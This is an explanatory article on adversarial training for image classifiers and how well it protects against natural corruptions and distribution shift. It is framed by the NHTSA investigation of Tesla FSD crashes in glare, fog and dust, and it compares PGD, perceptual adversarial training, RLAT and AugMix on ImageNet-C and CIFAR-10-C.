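# Adversarial training against distribution shift and natural perturbations

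## Why models that test well fail in use, and what adversarial training does

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on the worst inputs that a search can find close to ordinary ones. Researchers developed it to defend against attackers who change a model's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Inputs can also change without an attacker, because of fog, a cheap camera or an unfamiliar street, and a model that scores well on its test data often does much worse under these conditions. Any such difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. Training against an imagined attacker sometimes protects a model against distribution shift too, but this depends a good deal on which changes the imagined attacker may make.

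Driver-assistance software has recently had trouble in ordinary weather. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system (FSD) after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2024). FSD steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it detects the road through cameras alone because Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. By March 2026, the agency had listed nine crashes. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last investigative step in its procedure, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

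Tesla had added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software failed to detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes, and in each of those FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. Tesla told the agency that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The Christian Science Monitor noted that the company has also said repeatedly that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times.

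NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, calls glare, fog and dust "relatively common during vehicle operation". The case was still open in August, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to complete its answers to eight of the questions, and no recall appears to have followed by early December. None of these documents identifies Tesla's training data as the cause. Glare can wash out a camera image so thoroughly that no training would enable a model to detect the car ahead, and the remedy is then another sensor or an earlier warning. Better training can help only where the image still contains enough information and the model fails to use it.

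### What standard training promises

Write x for an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, y for its correct label, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on that one example. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

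minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

With enough training examples, and some limits on how freely the model can fit them, a low average loss on those examples implies a low average loss on new ones, provided the new ones come from the same source. Accuracy on unaltered test data from that source is called clean accuracy, and it is the figure most developers quote.

The average loss depends very little on inputs that the source rarely produces. If one photograph in a thousand shows fog, a model that gets every foggy photograph wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. That loss is easy to miss and hardly worth correcting if the correction makes the model worse on other photographs. If no photograph shows fog, the model's behaviour in fog has no effect on the loss. The average also doesn't measure how the model reaches its answers. One classifier may recognise a cow by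 its shape and another by the pasture around it, but if they make equally many mistakes on the training data, they score the same on the objective.

An obvious remedy is to add foggy pictures to the training data. This is a form of data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the data. It helps with the alterations the developer thought of, but the benefit carries over less well to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, cite earlier experiments in which further training on one type of blur did not make a network reliable on other blurs, and others in which training on specific corruptions failed to generalise. Developers cannot list every condition in advance, so a training method needs to help under conditions they did not anticipate.

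### Corruptions, natural shifts and broken correlations

Much of the evidence comes from image classification, and much of that from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. Researchers have built other test sets with the same labels to evaluate models under different conditions.

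Corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression degrade an input without any intent to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Three are types of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Software generates all of them, with a different fog pattern for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance under conditions new to the model.

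Researchers can compare the same photograph with and without simulated fog, so any change in the model's answer comes from the fog. But simulation leaves out other effects of real fog, which also changes how people drive, which lights are on and which pictures people take.

Natural shifts come from how people collected real data, not from software that alters existing pictures. ObjectNet is a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects, which people took in their own homes. They followed instructions on the object's position, the camera angle and the background, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. ImageNet-R (R for renditions) holds 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes in other forms, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and sculptures. A model that learned the texture of a goldfish's scales from photographs may fail to recognise an embroidered goldfish, though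 a person who knows what a goldfish looks like usually will.

A model can also fail on a sharp image when a correlation from its training data no longer holds. If nearly every cow in the training data stands on grass, grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanies the label without determining it. The cow's shape is a core feature because it determines the label. A classifier that relies on grass fails on an ordinary cow on a beach. Adversarial training can change how much a model relies on spurious features, and in some cases it increases that reliance.

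These categories overlap. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint but also uses unusual backgrounds, which break the correlation between objects and their usual settings, and snow can hide the grass that a model associates with cows. The categories are still worth separating because there is no obvious reason that a method that makes a model robust to pixel noise would also help it recognize a cow on a beach.

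### Scoring a model under shift

ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates for each model, and some corruptions are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a corruption c, with E(s, c) as the model's error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

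and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage:

mCE = 100 × (1/15) Σ CE(c)

A lower mCE is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and a worse model can score higher, as the small network SqueezeNet does at 104.4. ResNet-50, which is used in many robustness experiments, scores 76.7. This means that, averaged over the corruption types, it makes about 77 errors for every 100 of AlexNet's, not that it gets 76.7% of corrupted pictures wrong. Its scores on individual corruptions range from 57 for changed brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur, with fog at 66.

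Part of any such improvement is better classification in general. ResNet-50 errs on 23.9% of clean pictures and AlexNet on 43.5%, so ResNet-50 should do better on blurred ones too. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error to measure only the decline, the advantage disappeared, and robustness by this measure had, if anything, fallen between AlexNet and ResNet. Later work makes a similar correction with effective robustness, the accuracy under a shift beyond what clean accuracy would predict. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also points out that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C pictures in slightly different ways, so a gap of about a point between mCE figures from two papers may mean very little.

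Accuracy leaves out something that matters a good deal in a car. The defect that NHTSA alleges is a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver, which is a different thing from a wrong answer. For a classifier, the nearest standard measure is calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a model states and its actual accuracy. The usual calculation sorts predictions into bins by confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, then

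calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

with the sum running over the bins. Take 1,000 predictions. In 600 of them the model states 95% confidence on average and is right 90% of the time; in the other 400 it states 70% and is right half the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging and take the root at the end, which penalises large gaps more. A model can be well calibrated on clean pictures and badly overconfident in fog, so the figure means little unless one knows which data it comes from.

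### The min-max objective

Adversarial training changes one thing in the standard objective. Before the average, it puts a search for the most damaging change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, with one number for each pixel value, and S is the perturbation set, the changes that the search may try. The maximum inside the brackets, called the inner maximisation, finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each training example. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce that raised loss. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

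If the inner maximum is small for some example, the loss on that example stays small under every change in S, including changes nobody has tried. Standard training provides no such guarantee. The guarantee covers only changes in S, so the usefulness of adversarial training depends on the choice of S.

The usual choice is a ball, the set of all changes up to a certain size. Its radius, written ε, is the size limit, and the shape depends on how one measures size:

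- The l-infinity ball contains every δ whose largest single entry is at most ε: max |δⱼ| ≤ ε. Each pixel value may move by up to ε, and all of them may do so at once.
- The l-2 ball contains every δ whose ordinary Euclidean length is at most ε: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ) ≤ ε. The pixels share one budget, so a large change in a few places leaves less for the others.

An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in all. If each value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an l-2 radius of 3 allows the search to switch nine values all the way from 0 to 1, or to move every value by about 0.008, which is about two steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows it to move every value by up to eight steps. In either case, a person would have trouble seeing the difference.

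### Projected gradient descent, step by step

No formula gives the worst δ for a neural network, so one has to search for it. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. For an l-infinity ball it runs like this:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value, so that the search starts somewhere inside the ball.
2. Run the model on the altered picture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign at each pixel shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
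3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat the last three steps a set number of times, then update the model's parameters on the final picture, with its original label.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round of the search is

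xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

For an l-2 ball, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer than that.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, using seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A pixel with the value 100 can therefore range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient points upward every time, the pixel moves through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108, where it remains after the seventh.

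Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Seven steps and the final update require eight such pairs of passes, while standard training requires one, so the method takes roughly eight times as much computing per training example. Using fewer steps is risky. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a one-step attack with a large radius, the networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

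PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the peaks it reached were nearly equal in height, without outliers. They concede that a much higher, isolated peak could still exist. In this literature, "worst case" means the worst case found by a search, so a stronger search can later lower a published robustness figure.

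On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the larger network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the resulting network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network kept 98.8% clean accuracy and reached 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, whereas a one-step attack cut a standard network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image, although standard training worked on the same networks.

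### Why fog lies outside the ball

Distance between pixel values is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing. Light fog, for example, mixes every pixel with pale grey. If the mixture is 30% grey at level 230, a dark pixel at level 50 moves to 104, a change of 54 levels where the l-infinity ball of radius 8 allows 8. If the typical change across an ImageNet-sized picture is 50 levels, its Euclidean length is about 76 on the 0-to-1 scale, some 25 times the l-2 radius of 3. A new viewpoint can change single pixels even more. When the camera moves a little to the left, every edge in the picture shifts, and pixels that change from dark post to bright sky jump by 200 levels, though a person hardly notices.

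Enlarging the ball to include dense fog would also bring in images that no classifier can label reliably. Mądry and colleagues observe that an adversary who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Dense fog can easily move a dark pixel by 150 of the 255 levels, which is more than half, so a ball wide enough for dense fog also contains that grey image. During training, the model would have to give the right label to a blank image.

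Fog occupies only a small part of that ball, so it makes sense to search just that part. The min-max formula allows this because S doesn't have to be a ball. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mention rotations, shifts and smooth deformations as alternatives that others had studied, and they consider the right choice specific to each domain.

A second mismatch is between worst cases and typical ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the most harmful small change, tailored to the classifier. Natural corruptions such as weather are not chosen to fool a particular classifier, so a model trained for the worst case may gain protection it will never need, often while losing accuracy on clean inputs.

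### Where the lost accuracy goes

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which one can calculate that loss of accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature of the input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The input also has many weak features, say, 100, each drawn from N(0.3y, 1), a bell curve centred on 0.3y with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time.

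The average of 100 such features is still centred on 0.3y, but its standard deviation falls to 1/√100 = 0.1. The centre is now three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. Standard training encourages models to combine weak features this way, because using any feature that correlates with the label lowers the loss.

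An adversary who can move each feature by up to 0.6 (an l-infinity ball of radius 0.6) can shift all the weak features against the label. Their average then centres on −0.3y, and a classifier that uses the average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model towards the strong feature, and clean accuracy falls from 99.9% to 95%.

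Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on this task. When an adversary shifts the weak features of an example with label +1 whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same label, so if it is right about one, it is wrong about the other. The unaltered examples of this kind make up 5% of their class and the attacked ones 95% of theirs, which is 19 times as many, so a classifier with a clean error rate of e can have a robust accuracy of at most 19e. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%. The two can be equal only if clean accuracy falls to 95%. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

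It is less certain how well this explains real networks. The artificial task is designed so that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, but human vision suggests that such a classifier is possible for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that part of a network's accuracy may come from brittle features even where a better solution exists, and that adversarial training will remove that part. Their experiments only partly fit this explanation. With very little training data, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and the loss appeared as the data grew. The drop from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 fits the theory, but limited network size could explain some of it.

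The same arithmetic applies to natural shifts. Suppose fog wipes out the weak features but leaves the strong one intact. The averaging classifier drops to chance while the robust one stays at 95%, which makes up for the five points it loses on clean data. But suppose instead that the strong feature is spurious, such as the grass in photos of cows, and matches the label only half the time in a new place. Then the robust classifier drops to chance, while the averaging classifier is still right 99.9% of the time.

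## Training on small worst-case noise and testing on image corruptions

Even light fog lies far outside the usual ball, so there is little reason to expect adversarial training within that ball to help much against corruptions. For some years, the published results were mostly discouraging. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C. A standard ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 29.1% for the adversarially trained version. For the larger ResNet-152, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 35.0%.

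Results were a little better on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, found that adversarial training lowered the average error rate across four network designs from 29.0% to 27.2%. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, also found an overall gain when they tested the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. But under the most severe loss of contrast, that network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for a standard network.

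*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) pointed out that earlier studies had reused public models without adjusting the perturbation radius. The developers of those models had chosen a radius, commonly 8/255 on CIFAR-10, to resist attackers, and there was no particular reason to expect that value to suit blur or snow.

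### A radius of one step instead of eight

Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, at l-infinity radii ε from 0.1/255 to 16/255. For small radii, they replaced PGD with a single gradient step of length ε, which takes about twice the computation of standard training. One-step training can fail at large radii, so they used ten PGD steps at 8/255. They report accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions and five severities instead of mCE, because CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet to serve as the reference for mCE.

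On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, standard training gave 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training that changed each colour value by at most 1/255, or one brightness step, raised this to 82.7%, about a third fewer errors, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.1% to 93.3%. At the usual limit of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly worse than with standard training. Adversarial training within an l-2 ball of radius 0.1 did slightly better than at 1/255, with 83.4% on corrupted images and 93.6% on clean ones. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, a change of that size is less than half a brightness step per value.

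Kireev and colleagues attribute the optimal radius to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which Tsipras and colleagues illustrate with an artificial task. Training with a larger radius makes the model use fewer of the features that help on clean images, and most of those features also help on corrupted images. Once clean accuracy drops far enough, accuracy on corrupted images drops too.

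Calibration also improved on corrupted images, where calibration error fell from 16.6% to 10.8% with the l-infinity model and to 10.5% with the l-2 model. On clean images it rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9% and 3.7% respectively. Calibration error is a poor guide for choosing the radius because it tended to keep falling as the radius grew. Kireev and colleagues note that a classifier that assigns every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated but useless.

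### Which corruptions improve

The average conceals large differences between corruptions. This table gives the accuracy of the l-2 models on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent, at several of the radii that Kireev and colleagues tried:

| Corruption | Standard | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
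| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Low contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and low contrast at every radius tested, including the smallest, so tuning the radius cannot prevent the loss. Not every form of adversarial training causes this loss. In the same experiments, AdvProp, a variant that the next section describes, kept 88.2% accuracy on fog.

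Kireev and colleagues do not establish the cause. One plausible explanation is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, so the edge of a wing or an ear becomes a faint change in brightness. Adversarial training teaches a network not to change its prediction in response to faint differences, which are most of the differences left in a foggy image.

Roughly two thirds of the 8.8-point gain in overall average accuracy came from the three noise corruptions, where accuracy rose from about 53% to 82% at radius 0.1. On the other 12 corruptions, average accuracy rose from about 80% to 84%. That gain is real, and it extends to blurs and compression that look nothing like the training noise, but it is less than half the size of the overall gain.

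The improvement nearly vanished on larger images. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, because searching over radii on the full dataset would have required too much computation. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with l-infinity adversarial training and 48.4% with l-2 adversarial training. The l-2 model's clean accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 86.6% for the standard model. On corrupted images, the l-2 model was slightly worse than the standard one at the two mildest severities and about two and a half points better at the most severe. The l-infinity model's calibration error was 12.4%, up from 10.0% with standard training. A well-chosen radius therefore avoids the ten-point losses that Rusak and colleagues measured, but this experiment gives little reason to expect as large a benefit on ordinary photographs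 as on CIFAR.

### How a tiny ball protects against large noise

Most corruptions move a CIFAR-10 image by an l-2 distance of between 1 and 13, at least ten times the training radius of 0.1. Ford and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of how training at a small radius can protect against much larger changes, at least for random noise.

Suppose a classifier's boundary is flat and the nearest misclassified point lies at distance d from a clean picture. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate under noise is therefore

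μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.23, the error rate is 1%.

The noise as a whole is much longer than 0.23. Its typical length is σ√n for a picture with n values, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and causes no errors. If training pushes the boundary back by 0.1, to d = 0.33, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.05%, so a shift less than a fiftieth as long as the noise removes most of the errors.

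Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues measured several networks and found that the distance to the nearest error was close to this prediction for most test pictures. Kireev and colleagues think a similar mechanism may explain their results, though they concede that their corruptions are more varied. The argument fits the large gains on noise well. It does not guarantee that fog is harmless, because fog shifts the whole picture in a coordinated way.

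### Gaussian noise on every image fits one noise level

If protection against random noise is what matters, a developer could skip the search and simply train on random noise. Gaussian augmentation does this by minimising the average loss over random δ,

average over δ ~ N(0, σ²I) of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where adversarial training minimises the maximum. Kireev and colleagues applied such noise to every training image and got 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C, below the 83.4% of l-2 adversarial training, with clean accuracy down to 92.5%. Outside the three noise corruptions, this model averaged about 79%, marginally worse than standard training.

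The length of the noise is again the problem. With σ = 0.05, nearly every noisy picture lies about 2.8 from its original, so the training data form a thin shell around each clean picture, with almost nothing inside. A low average loss on the shell does not imply a low loss in the interior, where the clean picture is. To check this, Kireev and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 test images while they raised σ from 0 to 0.1. The noise-trained network's loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05, the level used in training, and rose both as σ increased and as it fell to zero. They call this σ-overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted one noise level as well as one type of noise.

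Adversarial training showed no such dip. In principle, if the maximum loss over a ball is low, the loss is low everywhere inside it. However, a single step of length ε always lands on the ball's surface, so the one-step method doesn't train on the interior either. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the size of the perturbation also matters, because one of length 0.1 stays much closer to the clean image than one of length 2.8.

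Rusak and colleagues had already used a simple remedy, adding noise to only half of each batch, the group of images used for one parameter update. This solved the problem on CIFAR-10, where Kireev and colleagues' accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 92.5% to 93.2% on clean images. These gains may not all be due to the clean half, since they tuned σ separately for each scheme and the half-batch model used 0.1 instead of 0.05. On ImageNet-100, accuracy on corrupted images rose more, from 46.7% to 55.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.8%. The problem was only reduced there, as the loss still peaked at a noise level of about 0.2, below the level used in training.

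Half-batch Gaussian noise thus scores higher than l-2 adversarial training on both benchmarks. The comparison gives half-batch noise an advantage, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and two others resemble it. On the remaining CIFAR-10-C corruptions, which are new to both methods, the averages are almost identical, at 83.9% for half-batch noise and 83.8% for l-2 adversarial training. Adversarial training does outperform Gaussian noise that is badly applied.

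Rusak and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, Adversarial Noise Training, which searches for the worst *distribution* of noise instead of the worst change to each picture. A small second network turns random numbers into noise of a fixed total length, treating each pixel independently, and learns to raise the classifier's loss. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating this noise generator. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% receives the current generator's noise, and 20% receives noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays resistant to them. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 51.1%, while well-tuned Gaussian noise alone reached 49.4%. Excluding the noise corruptions from the test, Adversarial Noise Training scored 47.7% and Gaussian noise 47.1%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 76% with both methods.

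### A distance closer to human vision

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a corruption lowers accuracy. In CIFAR-10-C, the most severe fog is at an l-2 distance of 10.2 from the original image and the most severe brightness change is at 13.0, yet fog lowers accuracy far more. For elastic distortion, the l-2 distance even shrinks as the severity increases. A ball defined by a better distance might contain more of the corruptions that lower accuracy.

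Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares two pictures by their effect inside a neural network. The calculation, in the version that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use, goes as follows:

1. Run each picture through an image classifier and record the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces.
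2. At every position in a layer, rescale the activations to a combined length of 1, so that layers with large numbers do not dominate.
3. Divide each layer's activations by √(width × height) of that layer, and join them all into one long vector φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.

The LPIPS distance is d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂. A low distance means that the network processes the two images similarly, however much their pixels differ.

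Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with human judgement. Online participants saw an original image and an altered one for one second each, in random order with a short blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with LPIPS computed from AlexNet. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks a standard network's error rate across severities better than l-2 distance does, except for noise corruptions.

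### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues put the LPIPS ball into the min-max objective:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over x̃ with d(x̃, x) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

The maximum is hard to find because no formula returns a stray picture to this ball, as cutting off excess pixel changes does for l-infinity. Their solution is to let the search leave the ball and charge it for doing so. It maximises

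loss − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

so that the penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. During training, λ rises on a fixed schedule over ten steps, with no projection at the end. A few of the training pictures may therefore lie slightly outside the ball, which does no harm in training but would be unacceptable in a test.

Perceptual adversarial training aims to make a classifier resist attacks it was not trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-100 with five attacks: l-infinity noise, l-2 noise, changes to the JPEG encoding, spatial warping and recolouring. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all five. Perceptual adversarial training scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for l-2 adversarial training and 0.5% for l-infinity adversarial training, so it generalised across types of attack much better than the earlier methods.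 However, its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, against 89.1% for standard training, and their strongest perceptual attack cut its accuracy to 2.4%.

Its benefit against ordinary corruptions depends on which score is used. Laidlaw and colleagues report relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds to a model's clean errors, divided by the same figure for AlexNet. On the corrupted ImageNet-100 pictures, their model scored 0.37, better than 0.41 for l-2 adversarial training and 0.55 for standard training. But a model that is already wrong on many clean pictures has fewer correct answers to lose, and Kireev and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would achieve a perfect zero. They measured the plain accuracy of a model that Laidlaw and colleagues had supplied, and it classified 45.2% of corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 47.5%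 for a smaller network with standard training. The supplied model was more accurate only at the two highest severities, with 36.6% against 35.2% and 29.1% against 25.4%.

Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen their radius to resist attackers, the same problem that had spoiled the earlier results with pixel noise. When Kireev and colleagues tuned the method for corruptions on CIFAR-10, using the fast version of the search (Fast PAT), it reached 80.6%, or 82.4% in their breakdown by severity. Neither figure beats the result from the simple l-2 ball.

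### RLAT, one layer at a time

Kireev and colleagues proposed a cheaper approximation, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). Take the simplest case, in which the distance uses a single layer. Split the network into an early part φ, which turns a picture into activations, and a later part h, which turns activations into an answer. The perceptual search looks for a picture change δ that satisfies

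maximise L(h(φ(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

Now write δ̃ for the change in the activations, φ(x + δ) − φ(x). The later part of the network receives φ(x) + δ̃, so the problem becomes a search over δ̃, with one complication: δ̃ has to be a change that some actual picture could produce. RLAT drops this requirement:

maximise L(h(φ(x) + δ̃), y), subject to ‖δ̃‖₂ ≤ ε

The remaining constraint is an ordinary l-2 ball in activations instead of pixels, and projecting onto it is trivial. The search may now find activation changes that no image could cause, so its exact maximum is at least as high as that of the original problem, and the model trains against perturbations somewhat harsher than necessary.

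The full method perturbs the input, the first convolution and the four groups of layers that follow, each with its own budget. The budget grows with the number of values in a layer and shrinks with its depth. One training update then takes these steps:

1. Run the batch through the network with all perturbations set to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation at every chosen layer, all in one backward pass.
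3. Set each perturbation to its gradient, scaled to the full length of that layer's budget.
4. Run the batch again with the perturbations added, keeping pixel values within their valid range, and update the parameters on the resulting loss.

Kireev and colleagues timed the methods on one Nvidia V100 processor. Their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy and calibration error in per cent, are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Corruption calibration error | Hours |
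|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 0.8 |
| l-infinity | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| l-2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.5 | 1.3 |
| Fast PAT | 93.4 | 80.6 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 9.9 | 1.8 |

RLAT is about five times as fast as Fast PAT and more accurate on corruptions. It is only 0.7 points more accurate than training on the l-2 ball, and takes half an hour longer. The difference is probably not due to chance, because three RLAT runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the order was the same on a larger network (85.5% for l-2 and 85.9% for RLAT). On ImageNet-100, RLAT reached 48.8%, only 1.3 points above standard training. It also did not improve accuracy on fog (76.7%) or low contrast (62.6%).

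### AugMix does better without any search

AugMix, a data augmentation method from Hendrycks and colleagues, is a strong alternative to the methods above. To alter a picture, it first applies three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotation, shifting, or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). It then blends the three results with random weights, and finally blends that mixture with the original. The blending adds variety while keeping the picture recognisable.

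An optional consistency loss then pushes the model to give similar answers to the original and two altered copies. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the three sets of class probabilities and M is their average, the added term is proportional to

JS = ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. JS is zero when the three answers agree exactly.

In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, AugMix with this loss reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C, 4.5 points above RLAT, and its clean accuracy of 95.0% was nearly the same as with standard training. On corrupted ImageNet-100 images it reached 59.3%, more than ten points above RLAT, and clean accuracy rose to 88.4%. A developer choosing between the two would have little reason to choose adversarial training.

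Kireev and colleagues argue that adversarial training and data augmentation can be combined. Adding RLAT to AugMix with its consistency loss raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. On ImageNet-100, corruption accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.1%. RLAT also improved three other augmentation methods, one by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and the other two by 0.6 points each on ImageNet-100. The extra layers account for only part of the CIFAR-10-C gain, since adding plain l-2 adversarial training to AugMix with its consistency loss already gives 89.0%.

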